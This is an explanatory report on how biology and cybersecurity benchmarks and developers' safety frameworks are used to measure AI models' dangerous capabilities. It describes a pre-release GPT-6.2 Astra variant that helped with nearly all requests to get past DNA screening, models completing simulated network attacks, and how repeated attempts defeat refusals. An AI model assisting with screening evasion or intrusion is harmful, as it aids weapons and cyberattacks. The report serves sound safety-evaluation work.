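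Until recently, design tools were of little use to anyone without training, because operating them takes expertise. AI agents could change that by running specialized programs for users who don't know how. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) describes agents that can plan, use outside software and carry out long sequences of steps on their own, and it treats their combination with design tools as a risk to examine separately. Models were already a great help with biological software in 2025. In one of the coding tasks set by Zhang and colleagues, novices scored 77.8% with AI and 16.7% without it.

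The tests also don't measure whether a person could obtain materials and equipment. The laboratory trial doesn't either, because these were already in the lab.

Intent is the other missing element. Past cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but they suggest that intent and money are not enough for a successful biological attack. In the early 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and its own laboratories. Its attempts to use botulinum toxin and anthrax caused no known deaths, but it later killed more than a dozen people with the nerve agent sarin.

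A group like that may have more to gain from AI than the novices in either study. Its members could describe a failed experiment accurately, recognize some of the bad advice, and use their existing lab skills to carry out the good advice. Hong and colleagues suggest that such knowledge lets trained researchers benefit from AI where beginners don't. Their trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant experience, so the small effect it found in novices doesn't set an upper limit for people with some training.

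## From cyber knowledge to working attacks

Hong and colleagues needed 153 people, a laboratory and eight weeks to measure how much AI helps beginners in biology. In cybersecurity, researchers can test a model much more directly by having it attack a practice computer and seeing whether it gets in. A program can check the result in seconds, and a successful attack harms nobody because the computer isn't connected to real systems.

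### Practice targets

Many of these tests borrow from capture-the-flag contests, in which human hackers must solve a security problem to reach a short piece of hidden text, the flag. Cybench, a widely used set, has 40 such challenges from four competitions. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) gave each model basic programming tools, let it submit up to three answers per challenge, and averaged the results of three runs.

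WMDP-Cyber, the cybersecurity part of WMDP, only requires a model to choose one of four answers. Some questions include code, but the model never has to run a program, or notice that an attempt has failed and try something else. Blind guessing would get about a quarter of the questions right, but it would almost never find the flag, or hidden string, in a capture-the-flag exercise.

Most contest challenges involve a single problem, but a real attack on a company takes many steps, so evaluators also build simulated networks. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot published the model's weights. They reported their findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to TechInformed's *Open weight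 AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the model completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. The network was deliberately vulnerable, and the evaluators had given the model initial access.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the chances of success at each step of such an attack. If all 32 steps are equally hard, a 10% chance of finishing implies about a 93% chance of success on each step (0.93³² ≈ 0.1). At 97% per step, the chance of finishing would be 38%. A small gain in reliability can therefore turn a model that nearly always fails into one that often succeeds. However, ten attempts give only a rough estimate, because one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

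Anterola and colleagues call a simulated network the best proxy available to the public, but not a direct estimate of how often criminals would succeed. Real networks have monitoring systems and staff who respond to intruders, but criminals can choose among thousands of targets and need only one to be badly protected.

### Amazon's Nova models

Amazon compared Nova Premier with its older model, Nova Pro, on both kinds of test. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) report that Nova Premier did clearly better on a collection of public cybersecurity questions but solved no more of the 40 capture-the-flag challenges. They concluded that greater knowledge had not made the model better at carrying out attacks.

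Their biology results, for which they published exact scores, showed the reverse of the cyber results, with practical problem-solving improving more than theoretical knowledge. Nova Premier scored 84% on WMDP biology and 66% on WMDP chemistry, only two and three points more than Nova Pro. On BioLP-Bench, the test of faulty laboratory protocols, the score rose from 10% to 23%.

The cybersecurity result shows that scores on knowledge questions can rise without a matching rise on hands-on tasks. It covers only two models from one company, so it isn't enough to tell how often that happens. The knowledge questions didn't come from WMDP, which Amazon used only for biology and chemistry. With 40 challenges, a score of 15% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so a real improvement of three or four challenges could easily go unnoticed.

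Safeguards make the result even harder to interpret. On simple challenges, Nova Premier worked out a plan and carried it out. On several harder ones it described a sound plan but stopped before finishing, and in at least one case Amazon's content filters blocked the last step. Krishna and colleagues suggest that safety training held the model back, but a model that doesn't know how to finish can behave in much the same way. To tell which explanation is right, Amazon would have to repeat the test with the safeguards off.

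*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scored above 85% on general cybersecurity questions and gained 7.5% on Cybench over Nova Pro, probably three more challenges out of 40. Most of the improvement was on easy challenges, and the model often needed guidance. Amazon's security experts then tested the model on more realistic practice systems, working alone and with human help, and judged that it would not enable moderately skilled attackers to find and use valuable new weaknesses.

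### The same models on both tests

Meta published a more direct comparison in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* in May 2026. It gave four open models WMDP-Cyber and three hands-on tests. On Cybench and a set of private challenges, a model passed a challenge if it succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. The last column shows the average share of steps each model completed on ten machines from Hack The Box, a training site for security specialists.

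| Model | WMDP-Cyber (%) | Cybench (of 40) | Private challenges (of 12) | Hack The Box steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5 | 7 | 1 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0 | 10 | 2 | 53.7 |
| Code World Model | 63.6 | 10 | 1 | 41.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4 | 11 | 2 | 41.9 |

In Meta's results, the models that came first and last on WMDP-Cyber swapped places on Cybench. But the 10-point gap between them on Cybench is smaller than the margin of error, which is about 14 points for a score of 11 out of 40. Their 9-point gap on WMDP-Cyber is much more reliable, with margins of about 2 points. The results therefore show that WMDP-Cyber failed to predict the order on Cybench, but not that models with more knowledge are worse hackers.

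Scores in the Hack The Box column closely follow those on WMDP-Cyber, perhaps because of how Meta ran the Hack The Box test. Meta told the models what kinds of weakness were present, and whenever a model failed a step, Meta supplied the result and let it go on to the next. This made each step resemble an exam question. None of the four models fully took over any machine. Knowledge may help a model with separate steps without enabling it to complete a whole attack, though with only four models this is a guess.

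Results for xAI's Grok models are also mixed. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), WMDP-Cyber accuracy rose from 79% for Grok 4 to 84% for Grok 4.1, while the Cybench score fell from 43% to 39%. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports higher scores on both tests for Grok 4.20, at 91% and 53%. The earlier fall on Cybench amounts to fewer than two challenges and may have been due to chance. The two scores probably rise together over long periods, because more capable models tend to do better on both tests, and move differently between models of similar ability.

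Hands-on test scores can also depend on the evaluators' setup. CAISI reported a Cybench score of 49.5% for OpenAI's gpt-oss, but Meta got 27.5% for gpt-oss-120b despite allowing ten attempts. Meta limited each attempt to 15 minutes and gave the models only two basic tools. It also found that gpt-oss sometimes offered general advice instead of acting. According to *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), a survey of published tests, adding good agent software improves results more than moving to the next generation of models. A low score may therefore only reflect a poor setup, and an attacker might use a better one.

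Short challenges are also becoming too easy. The same survey reports that by February 2026 the most capable models UK AISI tested solved almost all of its medium-to-hard tasks. Longer tests remained difficult for a while. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on its CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025. The best closed models had their first successes in early 2026, and Kimi K3 followed that summer. Grok 4.1 had already scored 84% on WMDP-Cyber in November 2025, so a very high score on that test did not show that a model could sustain a long attack.

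### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3. The model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during this training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both before publishing the weights and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

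Moonshot then compared two versions of the model on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software and allows three attempts per task. The version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, compared with 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3 and 85.7% for DeepSeek's competing open model, V4.1-Flash (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

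Removing the data cancelled only about a sixth of K3.1 Pro's improvement over Kimi K3 (9.5 of 57.2 points), and even that may overstate the effect. All four scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (19, 17, 7 and 18), so the test may have only 21 tasks, and the two versions of K3.1 Pro may differ by only two. Chance could explain a difference that small, but it probably doesn't explain the jump from 7 to 17.

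The scores also depend on the number of attempts allowed. If attempts are independent and all tasks are equally hard, the released model's 81% in three attempts means about 43% in one, compared with 54% for the unfiltered version. A fourth attempt would raise the released model's score to about 89%, close to the unfiltered version's three-attempt score. In reality, some tasks may be beyond the model however often it tries, but repeating attempts on a computer is easy.

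The most likely explanation is that much of hacking is ordinary programming skill. A model that can read unfamiliar code, predict what it will do and fix bugs in it can also find exploitable ones. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on a demanding test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, so the released model kept much of that skill. Biology may be easier to filter because more of the relevant knowledge is specific facts in recognizable papers.

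This was a partial test of filtering, however, because Moonshot removed data only from the later stages of training, and Kimi K3 could already solve a third of the tasks. A model that had never read about hacking might do worse, but it might also learn what it needed from documents a user supplied, as the filtered biology models in *Deep Ignorance* did.

Moonshot's result weakens the case for using WMDP-Cyber to judge whether unlearning has worked. RMU brought small models' scores on it close to chance, but a strong coding model might lose the tested knowledge and keep most of its ability to attack. Researchers could check this by giving the same model WMDP-Cyber and a hands-on test before and after unlearning. If its WMDP-Cyber score collapsed but its hands-on score fell by only ten points, the low WMDP-Cyber score would be falsely reassuring.

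### The attacks of autumn 2026

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC said attackers were combining automated tools, originally built for authorized security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It said they were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that AI gave them no abilities that a typical attacker lacked before but made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, 2026).

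No knowledge test gave useful warning of this. WMDP-Cyber scores had been climbing since 2024, from 55% for GPT-4 to 91% for Grok 4.20, and showed no turning point in the autumn of 2026. Most WMDP-Cyber questions are about finding weaknesses and writing programs to exploit them, but the attackers the NCSC described avoided much of that work by using existing tools against known weaknesses.

Hands-on tests came closer to predicting the rise in attacks. Models began to complete long simulated attacks early in the year, and UK AISI and CAISI found in July that a model about to become freely available could sometimes do so. But these results didn't show when real attacks would follow or how many there would be. The clearest warning came in June from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the US and the UK, which said AI would transform cyber operations within months. Even close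 observers recognized the rise late. On November 3 experts had still not seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws being found, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

A formula that Anterola and colleagues use helps explain why test scores are poor at predicting such a rise:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

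A good hands-on test gives some information about the chance that an attack will succeed. The NCSC's account suggests that the number of attempts also rose a lot because attacks became cheaper. If attempts triple and nothing else changes, expected harm triples but test scores stay the same. A model's price and the number of people who can run it without restrictions may therefore matter as much as its ability.

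The harm done by the rise is also hard to estimate. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even a large increase could be difficult to measure against such an uncertain baseline. Some of the reported rise may also reflect investigators getting better at recognizing AI-assisted attacks.

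### Defenders and the same knowledge

Finding a software flaw takes much the same skill whether the goal is to exploit it or repair it. Moonshot argued that open models let more organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said in November that AI was helping to find and fix flaws faster than ever. Large technology companies were repairing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the team behind Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, had fixed more than a thousand in its core software in a month.

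Another NCSC official, Dave Chismon, thinks attackers will gain more from AI for now. He argued in September that defenders can't yet use it as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if their program crashes someone else's computer, but a hospital that lets an AI agent change its systems has to be sure the agent won't break anything. Someone also has to install each repair, and a published repair can show attackers where the flaw was.

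The two views are compatible. Defenders with the staff to act on what AI finds may end up safer, while organizations that install updates late or not at all become easier targets. Moonshot says Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Defenders have a head start if they can use those models and make repairs within the three months, which owners of neglected systems are least likely to do.

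## How developers and governments use the scores

Defenders get a head start on attackers only if developers control who can use their newest models. Before release, developers decide who will get access, partly on the basis of test scores. Most large developers have published a safety framework that sets risk thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the developer has said it will add protections. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) calls these capability thresholds and reserves "risk threshold" for a stated probability or severity of harm. Developers mostly set thresholds for capability because it is easier to measure than risk.

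OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology is typical of those AI companies use. According to Anterola and colleagues, who compared the companies' definitions, a model reaches this threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Developers choose tests relevant to the threshold and often run them with the model's safeguards switched off. If the model reaches the threshold, or the developer can't rule that out, the developer adds safeguards such as filters and tighter security.

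### Ruling a danger out

Developers can use these tests mainly to rule out danger from weak models, because a low score is more informative than a high one. To establish that a model is dangerous, they would need a test showing that it provides everything an attacker lacks, and no set of questions does that.

Suppose a developer exempts any model that scores below 50% on a test from further checks. If 12 of 20 models score below 50%, experts only need to examine the other eight. If all 20 models score above 80% two years later, experts need to examine every one. Raising the cutoff to 90% would exempt some of them again, but the models wouldn't be any safer.

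WMDP's biology questions are already in this position, and so is the Virology Capabilities Test if the cutoff is the average virologist's score. A developer can then look for a harder test, or assume that the model may be dangerous and rely on safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met its High threshold, but treated the model as High. Anthropic had made a similar precautionary decision about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

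The essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all came to say that their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities and that safeguards kept the risk down. The quality of the safeguards then matters more than the test score. According to the essay, Anthropic and OpenAI published decent evidence that their safeguards were robust, while Google DeepMind published almost none.

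### xAI's disappearing limits

xAI came closest to writing the test scores into its rules. In a draft from February 2025, xAI (2025) listed both tests with limits still to be decided, and gave 15% on the virology test and 65% on WMDP biology as examples. The best models already scored 35.4% on the virology test, and GPT-4 had scored 82.2% on WMDP biology. A strong model could have met such limits only if xAI had removed some of its knowledge or counted refusals as wrong answers.

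xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated December 30, kept the two tests as measures of ability but gave neither a limit. Instead, xAI would accept a model for release if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a private set that xAI had built with SecureBio. Restricted topics included planning an attack and getting around controls on supplies. xAI also planned to add limits tied to other benchmarks.

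A limit on how many questions a model answers remains useful as models improve, because even a model that knows everything can pass by refusing. But an average can hide a serious failure, since a model that answers 1 in 25 questions might always answer the most dangerous one. A model may also refuse a question on one attempt and answer it on the next. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tries 14 times has a 51% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁴).

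In April 2026, xAI reported that Grok 4.20 had scored 91% on WMDP's biology questions and 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test before safeguards. In response, it added input filters for restricted biology and chemistry. To assess hacking risk, xAI relied on Cybench. Grok 4.20 did not outperform the best existing models on that benchmark, so xAI concluded that it didn't substantially increase the risk, even though it scored 91% on WMDP-Cyber.

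The same system card, the safety report that comes with a model, uses Humanity's Last Exam to measure overconfidence. The calibration error fell from 58% for Grok 4 to 19% for Grok 4.20 working as a single agent. The card doesn't report the models' accuracy on the exam, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from more correct answers.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on June 30, no longer names the virology test or WMDP and no longer contains the 1-in-20 limit. It allows xAI to choose among public and internal benchmarks, mentions risk tiers and safety margins without giving numbers, and leaves the final decision to an overall judgment of the evidence. There is a good reason for some of this flexibility, since a fixed list of tests goes out of date.

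However, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) places the model "below the FAIF safety thresholds on dual-use knowledge" (FAIF is the framework). Outsiders can't check this claim because the published framework contains no numerical thresholds for these tests. Grok 4.6 scored 90.0% on WMDP biology and 67.4% on the virology test. The virology score is about three times the average virologist's and more than four times the 15% in the 2025 draft. According to the card, the results indicate that the model would be of limited help to someone already trained, but this doesn't establish how much it would help a novice.

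### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known kinds of weapons. The higher threshold concerns expert-backed teams and new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

Anthropic has kept using the virology test. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* lists a score of 48% for Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic included a section on multimodal virology in a February 2026 system card. But the April 2026 version of its framework doesn't specify which results would put a model over a threshold. According to Anterola and colleagues, the framework calls for a compelling argument that the model doesn't significantly raise the chance of catastrophic harm, and Anthropic makes that argument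 in each system card.

The thresholds are also unclear. In its card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model had passed the lower one. It also acknowledged that the higher one, read literally, might already apply to many models, because they give "significant help" to people working on new weapons. Anthropic did not think this reading matched the risk it had in mind, and said it would probably revise the wording.

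Anthropic's trials with people come closer to a numerical rule. Participants who used Claude Opus 4 to write laboratory protocols scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. The figure for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just short of the threshold of 2.0 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and the published figures had no margins of error, so 1.97 could easily have been 2.1 with other participants.

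In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of new AI models, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in capability in advance. His doubt is well founded, because nobody can write an answer key for a weapon that doesn't exist, so the tests measure related skills. Those skills might improve gradually while the ability to combine them appears suddenly, as happened when models began to finish long simulated cyberattacks.

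OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both biology and cybersecurity, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card*, so this lower threshold no longer separates its own models. A model would reach the next level, "Critical", if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process of making one without human help. Anterola and colleagues noted that, as of July 2026, OpenAI had not published a test that would show when a model reaches this level in biology.

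Google's biology threshold covers models that help people with low or medium resources in a way that adds expected harm "at severe scale". The definition does not specify a test or a score. Marshall and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro reached Google's earlier alert threshold but stayed below the main one, and that Google added precautions. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) introduced the third version of Google's framework in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, and the company updated the framework in April 2026.

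### What GPT-6.2 Astra could do and what it would do

SecureBio received early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026. It sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and a final report on November 13, four days before the public release. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

It found no clear improvement in biological ability. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the virology test and did slightly better on human pathogens, but worse on general molecular biology and on a test of highly specialized knowledge. The new model was good at rebuilding published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, and sometimes beat the original results. In the exercise on getting past DNA screening, a variant without biological safeguards scored 69.8%, compared with 72.8% for the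 equivalent version of GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and also runs separate classifiers that can block them. The more important finding was that, with the classifiers off, the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused almost none of the requests in the DNA exercise, while earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. It sometimes replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, but a user could have applied the same help to the dangerous sequence. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

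Ordinary users probably would not have noticed, because the versions with full safeguards blocked these requests throughout. The missing layer would have mattered if someone had used a jailbreak to get past the classifiers, or if OpenAI had turned them off for a trusted customer who then misused the model.

The variants that took the virology test all scored between about 59% and 62%, but refusal rates in the DNA exercise ranged from 0% to 100%, so no knowledge test would have revealed the problem.

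### What a refusal test measures

SecureBio also tests models on BioTIER, its set of 542 prompts for measuring refusals. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts and sorted them by how much harm the answers could do. Of the prompts, 249 deal with the few topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, and 149 concern dual-use research, which a developer might let verified scientists ask about. A model should refuse both kinds when ordinary users ask. The other 144 are safe, though some touch on alarming subjects, and a model should answer all of them.

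The safe prompts prevent a model from getting a perfect score by refusing everything. Marshall and colleagues also varied the prompts' tone, length and framing so that a model can't pass just by reacting to words such as "dangerous".

With OpenAI's outer filters off, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones, according to SecureBio. The best performers combine both layers of protection and refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. These percentages don't measure danger by themselves either. A weak model that answers everything will fail BioTIER but may be of little use to an attacker. An expert model that refuses 90% of the high-risk prompts could still do harm by answering the rest. BioTIER also uses direct questions, so it doesn't measure how well refusals withstand determined jailbreak attempts.

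BioSecBench-Refusal applies the same idea to AI agents, with 61 routine research tasks and 46 that conceal a hazard. LatchBio, which ran the test on Grok 4.6, combined the success rates on the two kinds of task with a harmonic mean, which is low if either rate is low. An agent that refuses every dangerous task but completes only 20% of the routine ones scores 33%, compared with 60% under a simple average. xAI reports that Grok 4.6 refused dangerous requests more reliably than any other leading system in LatchBio's test, without doing worse on routine work.

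### OpenAI's newer tests

OpenAI has added private tests that are closer to research than to an exam. Turner (2026) highlights several in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. In Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that the result will support a given hypothesis. Seven academics supplied the 21 results, which are unpublished, so the model can't have read them in training. But with so few results, a few lucky predictions could change the score a lot.

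In EUREKA-Bench, the model invents methods for prediction tasks in computational biology, and is graded separately on accuracy and novelty. OpenAI reasons that creative research could lead to threats that nobody has thought to test for. This partly addresses Mowshowitz's concern, but inventing new software methods is only a proxy for inventing a new weapon.

Sequitur Research, a company, tested how much laboratory work GPT-6.2 Astra could do in a simulation. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and check the results, work that would take weeks in a real laboratory. It had to run the instruments, recover from its own mistakes and interpret the data without further guidance. The test covers much more of the process than a question about a failed experiment, but the simulated laboratory was advanced and well equipped. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying,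 so no result can cross a threshold.

OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get a version of the model without safeguards to suggest new biological threats. They used short, open-ended prompts, as someone without specialist knowledge might. They concluded the model was weak at this and struggled to combine known concepts creatively. That is reassuring about casual users, but two people using deliberately simple prompts can't show what a skilled and persistent team would get.

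Private tests have also become more important in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a test of 20 recently disclosed browser flaws. OpenAI built the test because it worried that models had already seen the answers to an older one. During testing, GPT-6 Astra found and used two undisclosed flaws, which is strong evidence of dangerous ability, although outsiders can't repeat the test.

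### Thresholds based on expected harm

The same capability can have different consequences at different companies. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step network attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classed the model as High, added safeguards and started a program for trusted users. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, but Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold.

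Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds based on expected harm. For each kind of attack, they subtract the expected harm without AI from the expected harm with AI to get the harm that AI adds. They then multiply this added harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model open to the public, lower if the developer vets users, and possibly higher if the developer publishes the weights.

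One estimate is that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks. California law uses $1 billion in damage to define a catastrophe. To keep the added harm below that figure, restrictions would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% (1/68) of the level under public access.

The team calls its inputs illustrative and leaves out any benefit to defenders. The comparison is also very strict, because the legal limit applies to a single incident, while the $68 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. The team estimates that all cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, so any model that raised it by 0.2% would be over the limit.

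Their proposed cyber trigger doesn't depend on these sums. A developer would add safeguards once a model completed the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of a confidence interval is above zero. They intended this to prevent one lucky run from triggering the safeguards. But with the type of interval they chose, any success puts the lower end above zero, so one lucky run would be enough. If the lower end had to be above 5%, a model would need at least three successes in ten runs.

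In biology, they conclude that there is too little evidence for a numerical estimate. There are almost no past attacks to learn from, so experts have to judge the chance of success at each stage. They do show how to combine these judgments. When an attacker has several ways past an obstacle, blocking one helps less than it seems. If three independent routes each work 10% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 27% (1 − 0.9³).

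They treat expert-level performance on the virology test as a precondition for the biology threshold. Models already meet it, so reaching the threshold would depend on estimates that AI had, for example, doubled an attacker's chance of success, with the gain coming mainly at practical stages such as obtaining materials. They exclude gains in planning and know-how because they think a lack of either no longer holds attackers back. This is questionable. If an attacker's overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, doubling the chance at any stage doubles the overall chance. Gains in planning and know-how stop mattering only once success at those stages is nearly certain, and a saturated test doesn't establish that.

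### What the law requires

The main laws affect the use of these tests only through the companies' own safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes two such laws. Developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework, with fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it.

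Neither the Code nor SB-53 requires WMDP, the virology test or Humanity's Last Exam. SB-53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, and developers choose how to test for that risk.

A test can therefore gain some legal weight when a company names it. xAI wrote its December 2025 framework to comply with SB-53, and the 1-in-20 limit gave regulators a number to check. The June 2026 version has no such number. A law that fines companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less, though xAI has not said this was why it removed the limit.

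Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The scores cover only what the companies wrote, and what they do may be better or worse. By the summer of 2026 the largest developers had published fuller frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found they still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides.

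Government institutes have mostly used the tests for research or advised developers. For the paper *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute helped use WMDP to measure the effects of filtering training data. In the United States, NIST worked with xAI, SecureBio and others to identify which steps toward building a weapon Grok should not help with.

### Ties between test makers and developers

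SecureBio tests models for the companies that license its benchmarks, and an industry-backed fund helped pay for the virology test. According to its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*, SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and does other assessments for free. It discloses whether the company paid, never accepts payment that depends on the results, and gives developers no control over its research.

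SecureBio also helped xAI build the questions for its 1-in-20 limit. This is useful work for an expert group, but it means SecureBio has advised xAI on its safeguards and also compares xAI's models with those of competitors.

The other test makers also have ties to AI developers. When xAI launched in July 2023, it named Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser. Its framework later listed two tests he had helped create. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025.

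None of this shows that any score is wrong. SecureBio published the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra even though the finding was unflattering to OpenAI, which had fixed the problem by then. Dependence on access may be a bigger problem than money, because a developer decides which versions an outside tester sees and for how long. SecureBio has promised to disclose publicly when it thinks its access was insufficient.
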